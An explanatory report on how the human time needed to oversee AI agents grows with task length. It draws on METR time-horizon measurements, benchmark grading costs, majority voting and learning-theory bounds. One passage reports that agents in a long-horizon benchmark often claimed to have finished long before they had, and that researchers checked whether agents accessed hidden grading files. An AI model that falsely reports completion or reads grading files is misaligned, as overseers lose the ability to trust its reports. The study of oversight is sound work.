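# How the Cost of Human Oversight Grows with the Length of the Task

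## What is being counted when oversight is said to cost more for longer tasks?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to judge what the system produces, both during training and in use. For the first chatbots, a person read two answers a language model had written to the same question and picked the better one, which took about a minute. Developers now also train models to work as agents, which take many actions in a row using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A single agent task can replace days of skilled human labour, and someone still has to judge the result. How fast oversight time grows with task length depends on what one counts as oversight time and as task length.

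### An agent builds a booking system

Suppose a dental clinic asks an agent for an online booking system. The agent reads the request, lists the files on the clinic's server, writes some code, runs it, reads the error message, edits the code, and continues like this for 400 steps until it reports that the job is finished. The full record of states, actions and outputs is a *trajectory*. The number of decision steps in it is the *horizon*, written $H$, so here $H = 400$. The agent chooses each action using its *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything the agent has seen so far, so a second attempt at the same request would come out differently. Training adjusts the policy to make good trajectories more likely.

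People supply the meaning of "good". A *judgment* is one act of human evaluation, such as a score, a label or a choice between two trajectories. An engineer might try out two finished booking systems and prefer the first. Training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) needs far more scores than people could give by hand, so developers often collect a limited set of judgments and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. In the common set-up the reward model gives each trajectory $\tau$ a number $r(\tau)$, and developers fit those numbers so that

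$$P(\text{a person prefers } \tau_1 \text{ to } \tau_2) = \sigma(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two trajectories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a trajectory that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance. The reward model can then score millions of trajectories that nobody has looked at. People pay for the judgments needed to make its predictions good enough.

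A program can score some work without a person looking at it. For example, an automatic test can confirm that two patients cannot book the same slot. A person still has to judge whatever the tests don't cover, such as whether the receptionist will understand the calendar.

The engineer can judge the booking system in two ways. Under *outcome supervision*, the feedback covers the whole trajectory or only its final result. The engineer opens the finished system, makes a few bookings and gives one verdict. Under *process supervision*, the feedback covers individual steps. The engineer goes through the log and marks step 61, where the agent stored appointment times without a time zone, as a mistake. After a single bad verdict at the end, the training procedure still has to work out which of the 400 steps caused appointments to show up an hour late, a problem called *credit assignment*. Step-by-step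 feedback provides that information directly, but it requires up to 400 judgments instead of one. Each of those judgments may be much quicker, though, so the number of judgments alone doesn't determine which method takes less of the engineer's time.

### Four meanings of "long"

People call a job long because it has many steps, because it would take a skilled person a long time (its *task length*), because the agent runs for a long time, or because it involves many consequential actions, meaning actions that are hard to undo or that affect people outside the agent's workspace. A job that is long in one of these senses is often long in the others, but the invented figures below, all for jobs at the same clinic, show how large the exceptions can be.

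| Job | Steps ($H$) | Task length | Running time | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the booking system | 400 | 24 hours | 3 hours | 5 |
| Copy the old records to a new server | 10 | 30 minutes | 2 days | 1 |
| Answer 1,000 unrelated patient e-mails | 3,000 | 3 minutes, 1,000 times | 1 hour | 1,000 |
| Delete the old database | 1 | 1 minute | 1 second | 1 |

Task length and running time commonly differ. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent often writes in one go what a person would write, run and rewrite.

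By contrast, METR would count the e-mails as a short task done a thousand times. Similarly, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A supervisor can read fifty of the e-mails, chosen at random, and get a fair estimate of how many of the thousand are wrong. The supervisor can't reliably judge the booking system from fifty random steps, because step 300 may depend on what happened at step 61.

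Real projects fall between these two. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, observes that debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to split among several people, that a day's programming splits badly, and that a month's work often goes better when split. On this view, very few tasks inherently take a year. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need alone.

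Task length also depends on which skilled person does the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. Something similar presumably holds for reviewers, so the engineer who built the clinic's website would judge an addition to it faster than a stranger would.

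Each sense of "long" affects a different part of the cost. Theorems about how many judgments training needs are usually stated in terms of $H$. The time a reviewer spends on one finished product depends more on task length. Running time determines how long somebody must stay reachable, and the number of consequential actions largely determines how often an agent should stop for approval.

### METR's time horizon

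The best-known measurements of how long a task AI systems can manage are METR's. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time (and so has nothing to do with $H$, despite the name). Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest were trivial, such as picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds). Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-card code took them eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task length. They then had each model attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to its success rate. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling choices, writes the curve as

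$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h$ the model's time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness with which success falls off. At $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. The fall is gradual. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length for 80% success was roughly a fifth of the one for 50%, and a curve with that slope still gives about 12% success on tasks ten times as long as the time horizon.

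In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports the result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This matches a rough calculation, since going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week in twenty months takes about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. The check is only rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

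A time horizon of a working week describes the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended. An agent that completes such a task will usually finish in much less than a week. The time horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations by one of its main authors, warns that even if a better model needs half as many human interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

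The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. According to the same note, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when METR applied the same method to visual computer use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. In METR's own newer tests, models also still fall short of people on work that no program can score.

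Even for software, the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to Cotra. One reason is a shortage of long tasks with measured human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its older suite in January, 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, but people had been timed on only five of them. The other times were estimates, and according to METR's analysis, one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the newest suite are also estimates.

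Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

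METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, the doubling time could change as well. For estimating the cost of oversight, an error in the time horizons is less of a problem than an error in the doubling time, because the first multiplies every year's cost by the same factor while the second compounds.

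### The cost formula

Let $N$ be the number of judgments that training needs to reach a given quality, and $c$ the human time that one judgment takes. Then

$$\text{training cost} = N \times c.$$

If a developer needs 10,000 judgments of six minutes each, the cost is 1,000 hours. Once the agent is in use, a second cost begins:

$$\text{deployment cost} = \text{runs} \times \text{checks per run} \times \text{time per check}.$$

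A software firm that runs its agent 200 times a month, with three *checkpoints* per run at which a person reviews the work so far for 20 minutes, spends 200 hours a month on checking for as long as it uses the agent. Failed runs add to this time. In a survey of capability metrics, METR describes "cost of pass", the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. Checking time can be calculated the same way. If half the runs fail and a person has to check all of them to find out which, each accepted result requires two runs' worth of checks on average. That assumes a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. GPT-5 failed every attempt on a third of the tasks, and no amount of checking would have produced a result to accept on those.

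Both $N$ and $c$ may depend on the length of the work. If $N$ grows as $H^a$ and $c$ grows as $H^b$, their product grows as $H^{a+b}$. The exponents add up, and small differences between them matter a great deal:

| $a$ (number of judgments) | $b$ (time per judgment) | Training cost when $H$ grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times |
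| 1 | 1 | 100 times |

The third and fourth rows have the same total, but the third calls for helping reviewers judge a long piece of work faster, while the fourth calls for a training method that learns more from each judgment.

Adding the exponents works only if both refer to the same kind of length. If the number of steps $H$ grows in proportion to task length, an exponent in $H$ is also the exponent in task length. But as models improve, an agent may take bigger steps, writing a whole module at once instead of a line. If $H$ then grows only as the square root of task length, an exponent of 1 in $H$ becomes 0.5 in task length.

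Combining the third row with METR's doubling time gives a yearly growth rate for hours of judgment, if we assume that $N$ stays fixed, that $c$ is proportional to task length, and that developers keep training on tasks as long as the current time horizon. A doubling every 3.6 months makes 3.3 doublings a year, and $2^{3.3}$ is about 10. A developer who pays for 1,000 hours of judgment this year would pay for 10,000 next year and 100,000 the year after, or about fifty people working full time. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the yearly factor would be 3.3. At the current pace, but with $N$ also growing in proportion to length, it would be about 100.

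This forecast depends on the two assumed exponents. The next sections test both, beginning with whether work that is ten times longer takes ten times as long to judge.

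## How much longer does one judgment take when the work is longer?

Whether a judgment takes longer on longer work depends on what the judge has to look at. If the engineer reads the whole 400-step log of the clinic's booking system at 30 seconds a step, one judgment takes three hours and 20 minutes, and a 4,000-step log would take about 33 hours. If the engineer only tries out the finished system, half an hour may be enough, and a system ten times as large might need two hours. An automatic test for double-booked slots takes no human time per run, however long the agent worked. With these invented figures, the exponent $b$ from the cost formula is 1 for reading the log, 0.6 for trying out the system and 0 for the automatic test.

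### Reading the whole record

Researchers were already timing judgments when the work consisted of short video clips. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games by showing people two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which showed the better behaviour. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer ones, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. A simple formula fits both findings:

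$$c(L) = c_0 + kL,$$

where $L$ is the length of the record, $c_0$ the time a judge needs to get oriented, and $k$ the reading time per unit of length. The exponent at a given length is then

$$b = \frac{kL}{c_0 + kL}.$$

If the engineer needs an hour to understand the clinic's request and its existing software, and then reads one step every 30 seconds, the exponent is 0.25 at 40 steps, 0.77 at 400 and 0.97 at 4,000. Measurements on short work therefore understate how fast the time for one judgment will grow on long work.

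Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which rating time was proportional to length. The system learned more from each longer clip but less per frame, so longer clips would have taken more of the raters' time for the same amount of learning.

The time needed to judge an agent's log may grow faster than linearly with the log's length, because judging a late step can mean going back to earlier ones, and a longer log has more earlier steps that could matter.

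Judging a long task sometimes takes about as long as doing it. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. Each replication takes an expert at least several days. In preliminary experiments, experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into requirements, and kept splitting these until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper. At five minutes each, grading one attempt would take about 35 hours.

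Much of this time goes to grading partial credit. Some requirements concern the code, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues note that matching results alone would define a successful replication, but they included the other requirements so that an agent would get credit for progress before it had matching results. A judge deciding only whether the replication succeeded would have had far less to read.

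### Judging only the product

Most clients never read a log. They look at what they ordered. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured how long this takes for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work from models and human professionals. Software recorded how long graders took the first time they saw a task, and the average was 109 minutes. Doing the task took professionals an average of 404 minutes, according to their own reports, which other experts checked. Judging therefore took 27% as long as doing. (A separate summary of the same tasks gives a mean of 9.5 hours, which would lower the figure to 19%.)

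This ratio limits how much time an agent can save if a person always checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes time $M$, the review $R$ and the task itself $T$, and the model succeeds with probability $w$, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)\,T.$$

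GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times faster than people, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. At those rates, the professional needs about 360 minutes instead of 404, which is only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been better off working alone.

Today's models succeed much more often, but $w$ can't exceed 1. Even with a model as fast as GPT-5 that never failed, a professional who reviewed everything would spend about 113 minutes per task and work 3.6 times as fast as before. That ceiling will stay at about 3.6 however long the tasks become if review time grows in proportion to task length, and it will rise only if review time grows more slowly.

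*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, describes far quicker judgments of longer work. They collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators compared an agent's version with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They had at most 20 or 30 minutes per project, which is less than 2% of the average working time.

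The researchers set that figure as a budget, so it doesn't establish how long a reliable verdict takes. The evaluators also had an accepted version of the same project, which a client ordering new work doesn't have. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that was awkward to evaluate, including back-end programming, which their web-based viewer couldn't handle, and search-engine optimisation, where the results take time to appear.

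Probably more important, nearly all of the agents' work was bad. The best agent in 2025 met the standard on 2.5% of projects. An evaluator can reject a project at the first serious flaw but has to check everything before accepting it, so a quick look would often have been enough. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard on 41.3% of projects at high effort. About two in five of that model's projects therefore have no disqualifying flaw, and an evaluator will presumably need longer to be sure of that.

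The low success rate also inflates the evaluators' agreement rate. A majority of three votes decided each case, and evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

| Source | Time to do the work | Time for one judgment | What the judge examined |
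|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 6.7 hours on average | 1.8 hours on average | Finished work and reference files |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 28.9 hours on average | At most 20 or 30 minutes | Finished work beside an accepted version |
| Starace and colleagues | Several days or more | Tens of hours | Code, run logs and results, against hundreds of requirements |

In these figures, judging time depends much more on what the judge had to examine than on task length. They don't yield an exponent, because the kind of work and the kind of verdict change from row to row. Estimating one would require timing the same kind of judgment on short and long tasks of the same kind. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses newer records of how long experts took on the 220 GDPval tasks, alone and with AI. The times with AI combine setup, prompting, monitoring, review and correction, including waits for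 the model, so they measure the total time a professional spends using and supervising the model, but not the time one judgment takes.

We might expect the time needed to judge a product to grow more slowly than linearly with the length of the work, because the judge can ignore the many failed attempts and dead ends in a long project. But products also get harder to judge when their parts interact. A booking system with 10 features has 45 pairs of features that could interfere with each other, and one with 20 features has 190. A reviewer who tried every pair would need about four times as long for twice the features, an exponent of about 2. Reviewers rarely try every pair. They try the likely combinations and miss more faults, so some of the effect of longer work is lower accuracy rather than longer judging time.

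### Repeating judgments that are often wrong

If a quick judgment is unreliable, several people may have to repeat it. The experts in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings.

Suppose each comparison has one right answer and each expert finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this equal to 0.71 gives $p \approx 0.82$. A majority of $n$ experts, with $n$ odd, is right with probability

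$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Accuracy of one judge | Votes needed for about 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |

If each reviewer is right 82% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 96% of the time. But five reviews of 109 minutes each take nine hours, and a professional could do the average task in less than seven, so a dependable verdict would take more human time than the work itself. This calculation treats all disagreement as error, although some of it is surely a matter of taste, which more votes won't settle. Verdicts used for training may also not have to be as reliable as those a client needs, since a reward model can average out random errors over many examples.

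The number of votes needed grows roughly as $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the accuracy of a single judge, so a small loss of accuracy adds many votes when judges are already close to guessing. Suppose that tenfold longer work takes ten times as long to read and that accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. A verdict with 95% accuracy then needs 15 votes instead of 7, and about 21 times as much reading time in total.

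Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than noticing the failure. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, in which people had marked the agent and the step responsible. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. The same year, Darshan Deshpande and colleagues built TRAIL, a dataset of 148 agent logs in which people had marked the errors. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Current models are much stronger, so automated help is probably better now than these results suggest. Neither dataset measures how accurate people are, because people's labels served as the correct answers.

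Voting can identify the right step even when each judge finds it only 14% of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered over a hundred other steps, the right step may still get the most votes. But wrong answers often cluster, because many judges will blame the step where the error message appeared instead of the earlier step that caused it. Extra votes then make the wrong answer look more certain.

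The same problem affects simple yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, but half of the errors occur on the 10% of cases that fool everyone. On the other 90%, the judges err independently. Seven votes then give an accuracy of 90%, compared with 97% if all errors were independent. Even seven hundred votes would not raise the accuracy above 90%.

The booking system's missing time zone could be such a case. If the clinic is in London and the reviewers try the system in January, every appointment shows up at the right time until the clocks change in March. A second reviewer would add almost nothing by clicking through the same screens, but might find the fault by reading the code or booking an appointment for July.

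### Work without a quick, clear verdict

For some work, even an expert with plenty of time has no agreed standard to apply. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. However, Faisal reports that on the design task Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

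The judges in the design task were the researchers whose work a good model would take over, so each judgment used time that the model was supposed to save. The update also includes few such tasks, which Faisal says makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that hard-to-verify tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

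Some judgments also require a long wait. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A supervisor might have to wait a year before judging whether the choice was good, even if the judgment itself takes only an hour. The cost per judgment $c$ counts human hours, so it leaves out this delay.

The human comparison runs that METR uses to measure task length are a separate cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting task development. The hours grow in proportion to task length, because a person has to do the whole job and can't take the shortcuts a judge can. At 320 hours per task, the same plan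 would need 32,000 hours. This helps explain why most of the human times in METR's newest suite are estimates.

A comparison run only has to be done once, since the result can be reused for every model that attempts the task later. But on hard-to-score tasks, each attempt has to be graded.

### Letting a machine check the work

The time a person needs to check a mathematical proof can be almost independent of its length if a computer can check the steps. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) reported that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach until Anthropic's AI, Claude, "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is 17 million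 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A person reading one line every five seconds would need almost 24,000 hours, or about twelve working years, to read it.

Lean can replace this reading because a small core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mistake anywhere in the 17 million lines would make the check fail. People therefore don't have to follow the argument, but they do have to confirm that the theorem at the end says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short:

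$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\; s \neq 1 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, $s$ is a complex number and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is its real part. A reader has to check the formal version of this line and every definition it relies on. If a faulty definition had turned $\zeta$ into a function that is never zero, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The reader also has to understand the condition $s \neq 1$. The true zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's library assigns it one, and the theorem has to exclude that point. Finally, someone has to check that the proof uses no extra assumptions, which is quick because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

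The human time thus depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not of the proof. A shorter proof is better, however, for understanding why the hypothesis is true. A version with 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

Few tasks are specified as completely as a theorem. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on real programming problems. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Reviewers checked a subset of its changes by hand and found none that the maintainers could have adopted without revision. The tests checked whether the code worked, but maintainers care about more than that. Judging the rest can take longer as the work gets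 longer, even if the tests take no human time.

Somebody also has to build and maintain the automated check. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents three hours for each of 77 tasks and had a program score their progress every 30 minutes. Paying people to do this for more than a thousand runs would have been expensive. The researchers also couldn't have relied on the agents' own reports, because the fastest models often claimed to have finished long before they had. But the researchers first had to repair three defects that kept some tasks from producing scores. They also separated the scoring from the running agent and checked whether agents in successful runs had accessed hidden grading files.

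They saved work on 30 of the tasks by starting from programs that already worked. They ran each program on a range of inputs, showed the agent six of the results, and held back three for grading. The program supplied the right answers, so nobody had to write them. This is only possible if a working version already exists, which is rarely true of something a client wants built.

If building a check takes $S$ hours and people use it on $m$ attempts, building it adds $S/m$ hours to each judgment. The requirements for PaperBench took several weeks per paper to write. Starace and colleagues had a language model grade 646 runs against them, or about 32 per paper. If we assume three 40-hour weeks of writing per paper, that comes to a little under four hours per run, compared with tens of hours for grading by hand. In training, where a model may attempt the same task thousands of times, $S/m$ becomes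 tiny. The dental clinic orders its booking system once, so $m$ is 1, and the engineer may well need less time to try out the system than to write a complete set of tests for it.

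## How many whole-task judgments does learning need as steps are added?

An engineer who tries out a finished booking system gives one judgment, whether the agent took 40 steps to build it or 4,000. But the longer trajectory has a hundred times as many steps that could explain that judgment, so training may need more judgments to learn which steps matter. With two options at each of 400 steps, there are $2^{400}$ possible trajectories, and a learner that needed a judgment on each would never finish. Since 2020, theorists have proved that a learner can often avoid this, because under certain assumptions about the task and the data, the number of judgments $N$ grows only as a fixed power of the horizon $H$. The exponent $a$ in the cost formula is then a number such as 1, 2 or 3.

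### One score per attempt

The theorems describe a task as a *finite-horizon Markov decision process*. The agent starts in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state, and continues until it has taken $H$ steps. Chance may influence the next state, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each step has a reward, a number for how much it contributes to the result. Under outcome supervision, nobody observes these numbers. The judge reports only their sum,

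$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h),$$

and the learner looks for a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$. Papers scale the total differently. Unless noted otherwise, it lies between 0 and 1 here, so a policy within $\varepsilon = 0.05$ of the best one loses at most five points out of a hundred.

We can work out the rewards of single steps from whole-task scores because different attempts share steps. If an attempt that stores the time zone scores 0.8 and an otherwise identical attempt scores 0.7, storing the time zone adds 0.1 to the score. When attempts differ in many places, their scores give a system of linear equations. If the scores are exact and the task has 400 two-way choices whose effects add up, 401 suitably chosen attempts are enough to solve the system.

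Real scores contain errors, and the agent also has to discover how its actions change the state. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analyzed how both affect learning. They wanted only one score per attempt because someone asked to score every action of a self-driving car might refuse or take too long, and users questioned at every stage of a website might lose patience and rate it worse. Their learner counts how often each state-action pair occurs in an attempt, fits a reward to each pair by least squares, and explores actions it has little data on. They measure its success by *regret*, the total amount by which its attempts fell short of the best policy.

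With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of up to 1 per step, the regret after $N$ attempts is at most of order $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithms. Dividing by $N$ gives the average shortfall per attempt, and dividing by $H$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This scaled shortfall falls below $\varepsilon$ once $N$ is of order $S^4A^3H/\varepsilon^2$, which is proportional to $H$ if the number of states stays fixed. If every step has its own set of states, $S$ also grows with $H$, and the exponent of $H$ rises from 1 to 5. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) uses this second convention and reduces the exponent to 4. If the learner already knows how actions change the state, the exponent falls to 2, which a lower bound shows is the best possible.

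The judge supplies only one number per attempt, but all of these learners also have the attempt's complete log. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Zhuo and colleagues that, without the log, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with $H$. Keeping a log is easy because it takes no human time, but deliberate exploration is harder to arrange. REINFORCE, a basic training method from which many methods for training language models descend, makes every action in a high-scoring attempt more likely. Efroni and colleagues point out that it can need exponentially many attempts when exploration is difficult.

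A yes-or-no verdict can be enough too. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) gave the learner one label per attempt, good or bad. They assumed that the probability of "good" is $\sigma(w\cdot\phi(\tau))$, where $\phi(\tau)$ lists $d$ known features of the trajectory and $w$ contains unknown weights. One term of their regret bound grows as $H^2\sqrt{N}$, which makes $N$ of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Another term makes $N$ of order $\kappa d^7/\varepsilon^2$. If every attempt is described by a fixed list of features, such as which of the clinic's requirements work, $d$ doesn't depend on $H$. If the features record the action taken at each step, $d$ grows in proportion to $H$, and the second term makes $N$ grow as $H^7$. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some attempts are almost certain to pass or fail, because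 another verdict on such an attempt adds little information.

Judges can also give grades on a scale with a few levels. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) argues that such a grade carries more information than a yes or no and is easier for people to give than an exact score.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Developers often have a collection of scored attempts and want to train a new policy without gathering more. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how much such a collection is worth if it contains only totals. They split the scored trajectories in half. Using the first half, they choose from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward models the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals:

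$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_i \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i,a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2.$$

They then use $\hat r$ to label every step in the second half, and run any training method that expects step-by-step rewards, as if a person had supplied them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

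The left side is the error in estimating how good the policy is, and the sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which has to be correct, and $C$ measures the data's coverage of what the policy does. Setting the right side equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{H^3\, C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten times as many steps, the guarantee requires 1,000 times as many judgments.

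This is an upper bound, so that many scored attempts always suffice under the assumptions, but training may need far fewer. For 400 steps, $C = 10$, a million candidate models, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and assuming the hidden constant is 1, the formula gives about a trillion scored attempts, which is more than any developer collects.

The factor of 1,000 also assumes that $C$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ stay the same as the task gets longer. A larger set of candidates adds little, since going from a million to a trillion models raises $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$ only from 17 to 31. But if each step has its own rule to learn, with $k$ candidates per step, then $|\mathcal{R}| = k^H$ and the logarithm contributes another factor of $H$.

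### Why coverage matters

Let $\pi_{\text{off}}$ be the policy that produced the data, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. *State-action coverage* compares the two policies one step at a time:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}.$$

If the new policy takes some action in some state ten times as often as the old one did, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at least 10. If the old policy never took that action there, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty. *Trajectory coverage*, $C_{\text{traj}}$, is the same ratio for whole trajectories.

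$C_{\text{traj}}$ can be far larger than $C_{\text{sa}}$. Suppose that the old policy picked the better of two actions half the time at each of 400 steps, that the new policy always picks it, and that earlier choices don't affect which states come later. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. But the old policy picks the better action at all 400 steps with probability $2^{-400}$, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$. A naive analysis of whole-trajectory scores depends on $C_{\text{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues proved that $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enough, which removes the exponential growth in cases like this one.

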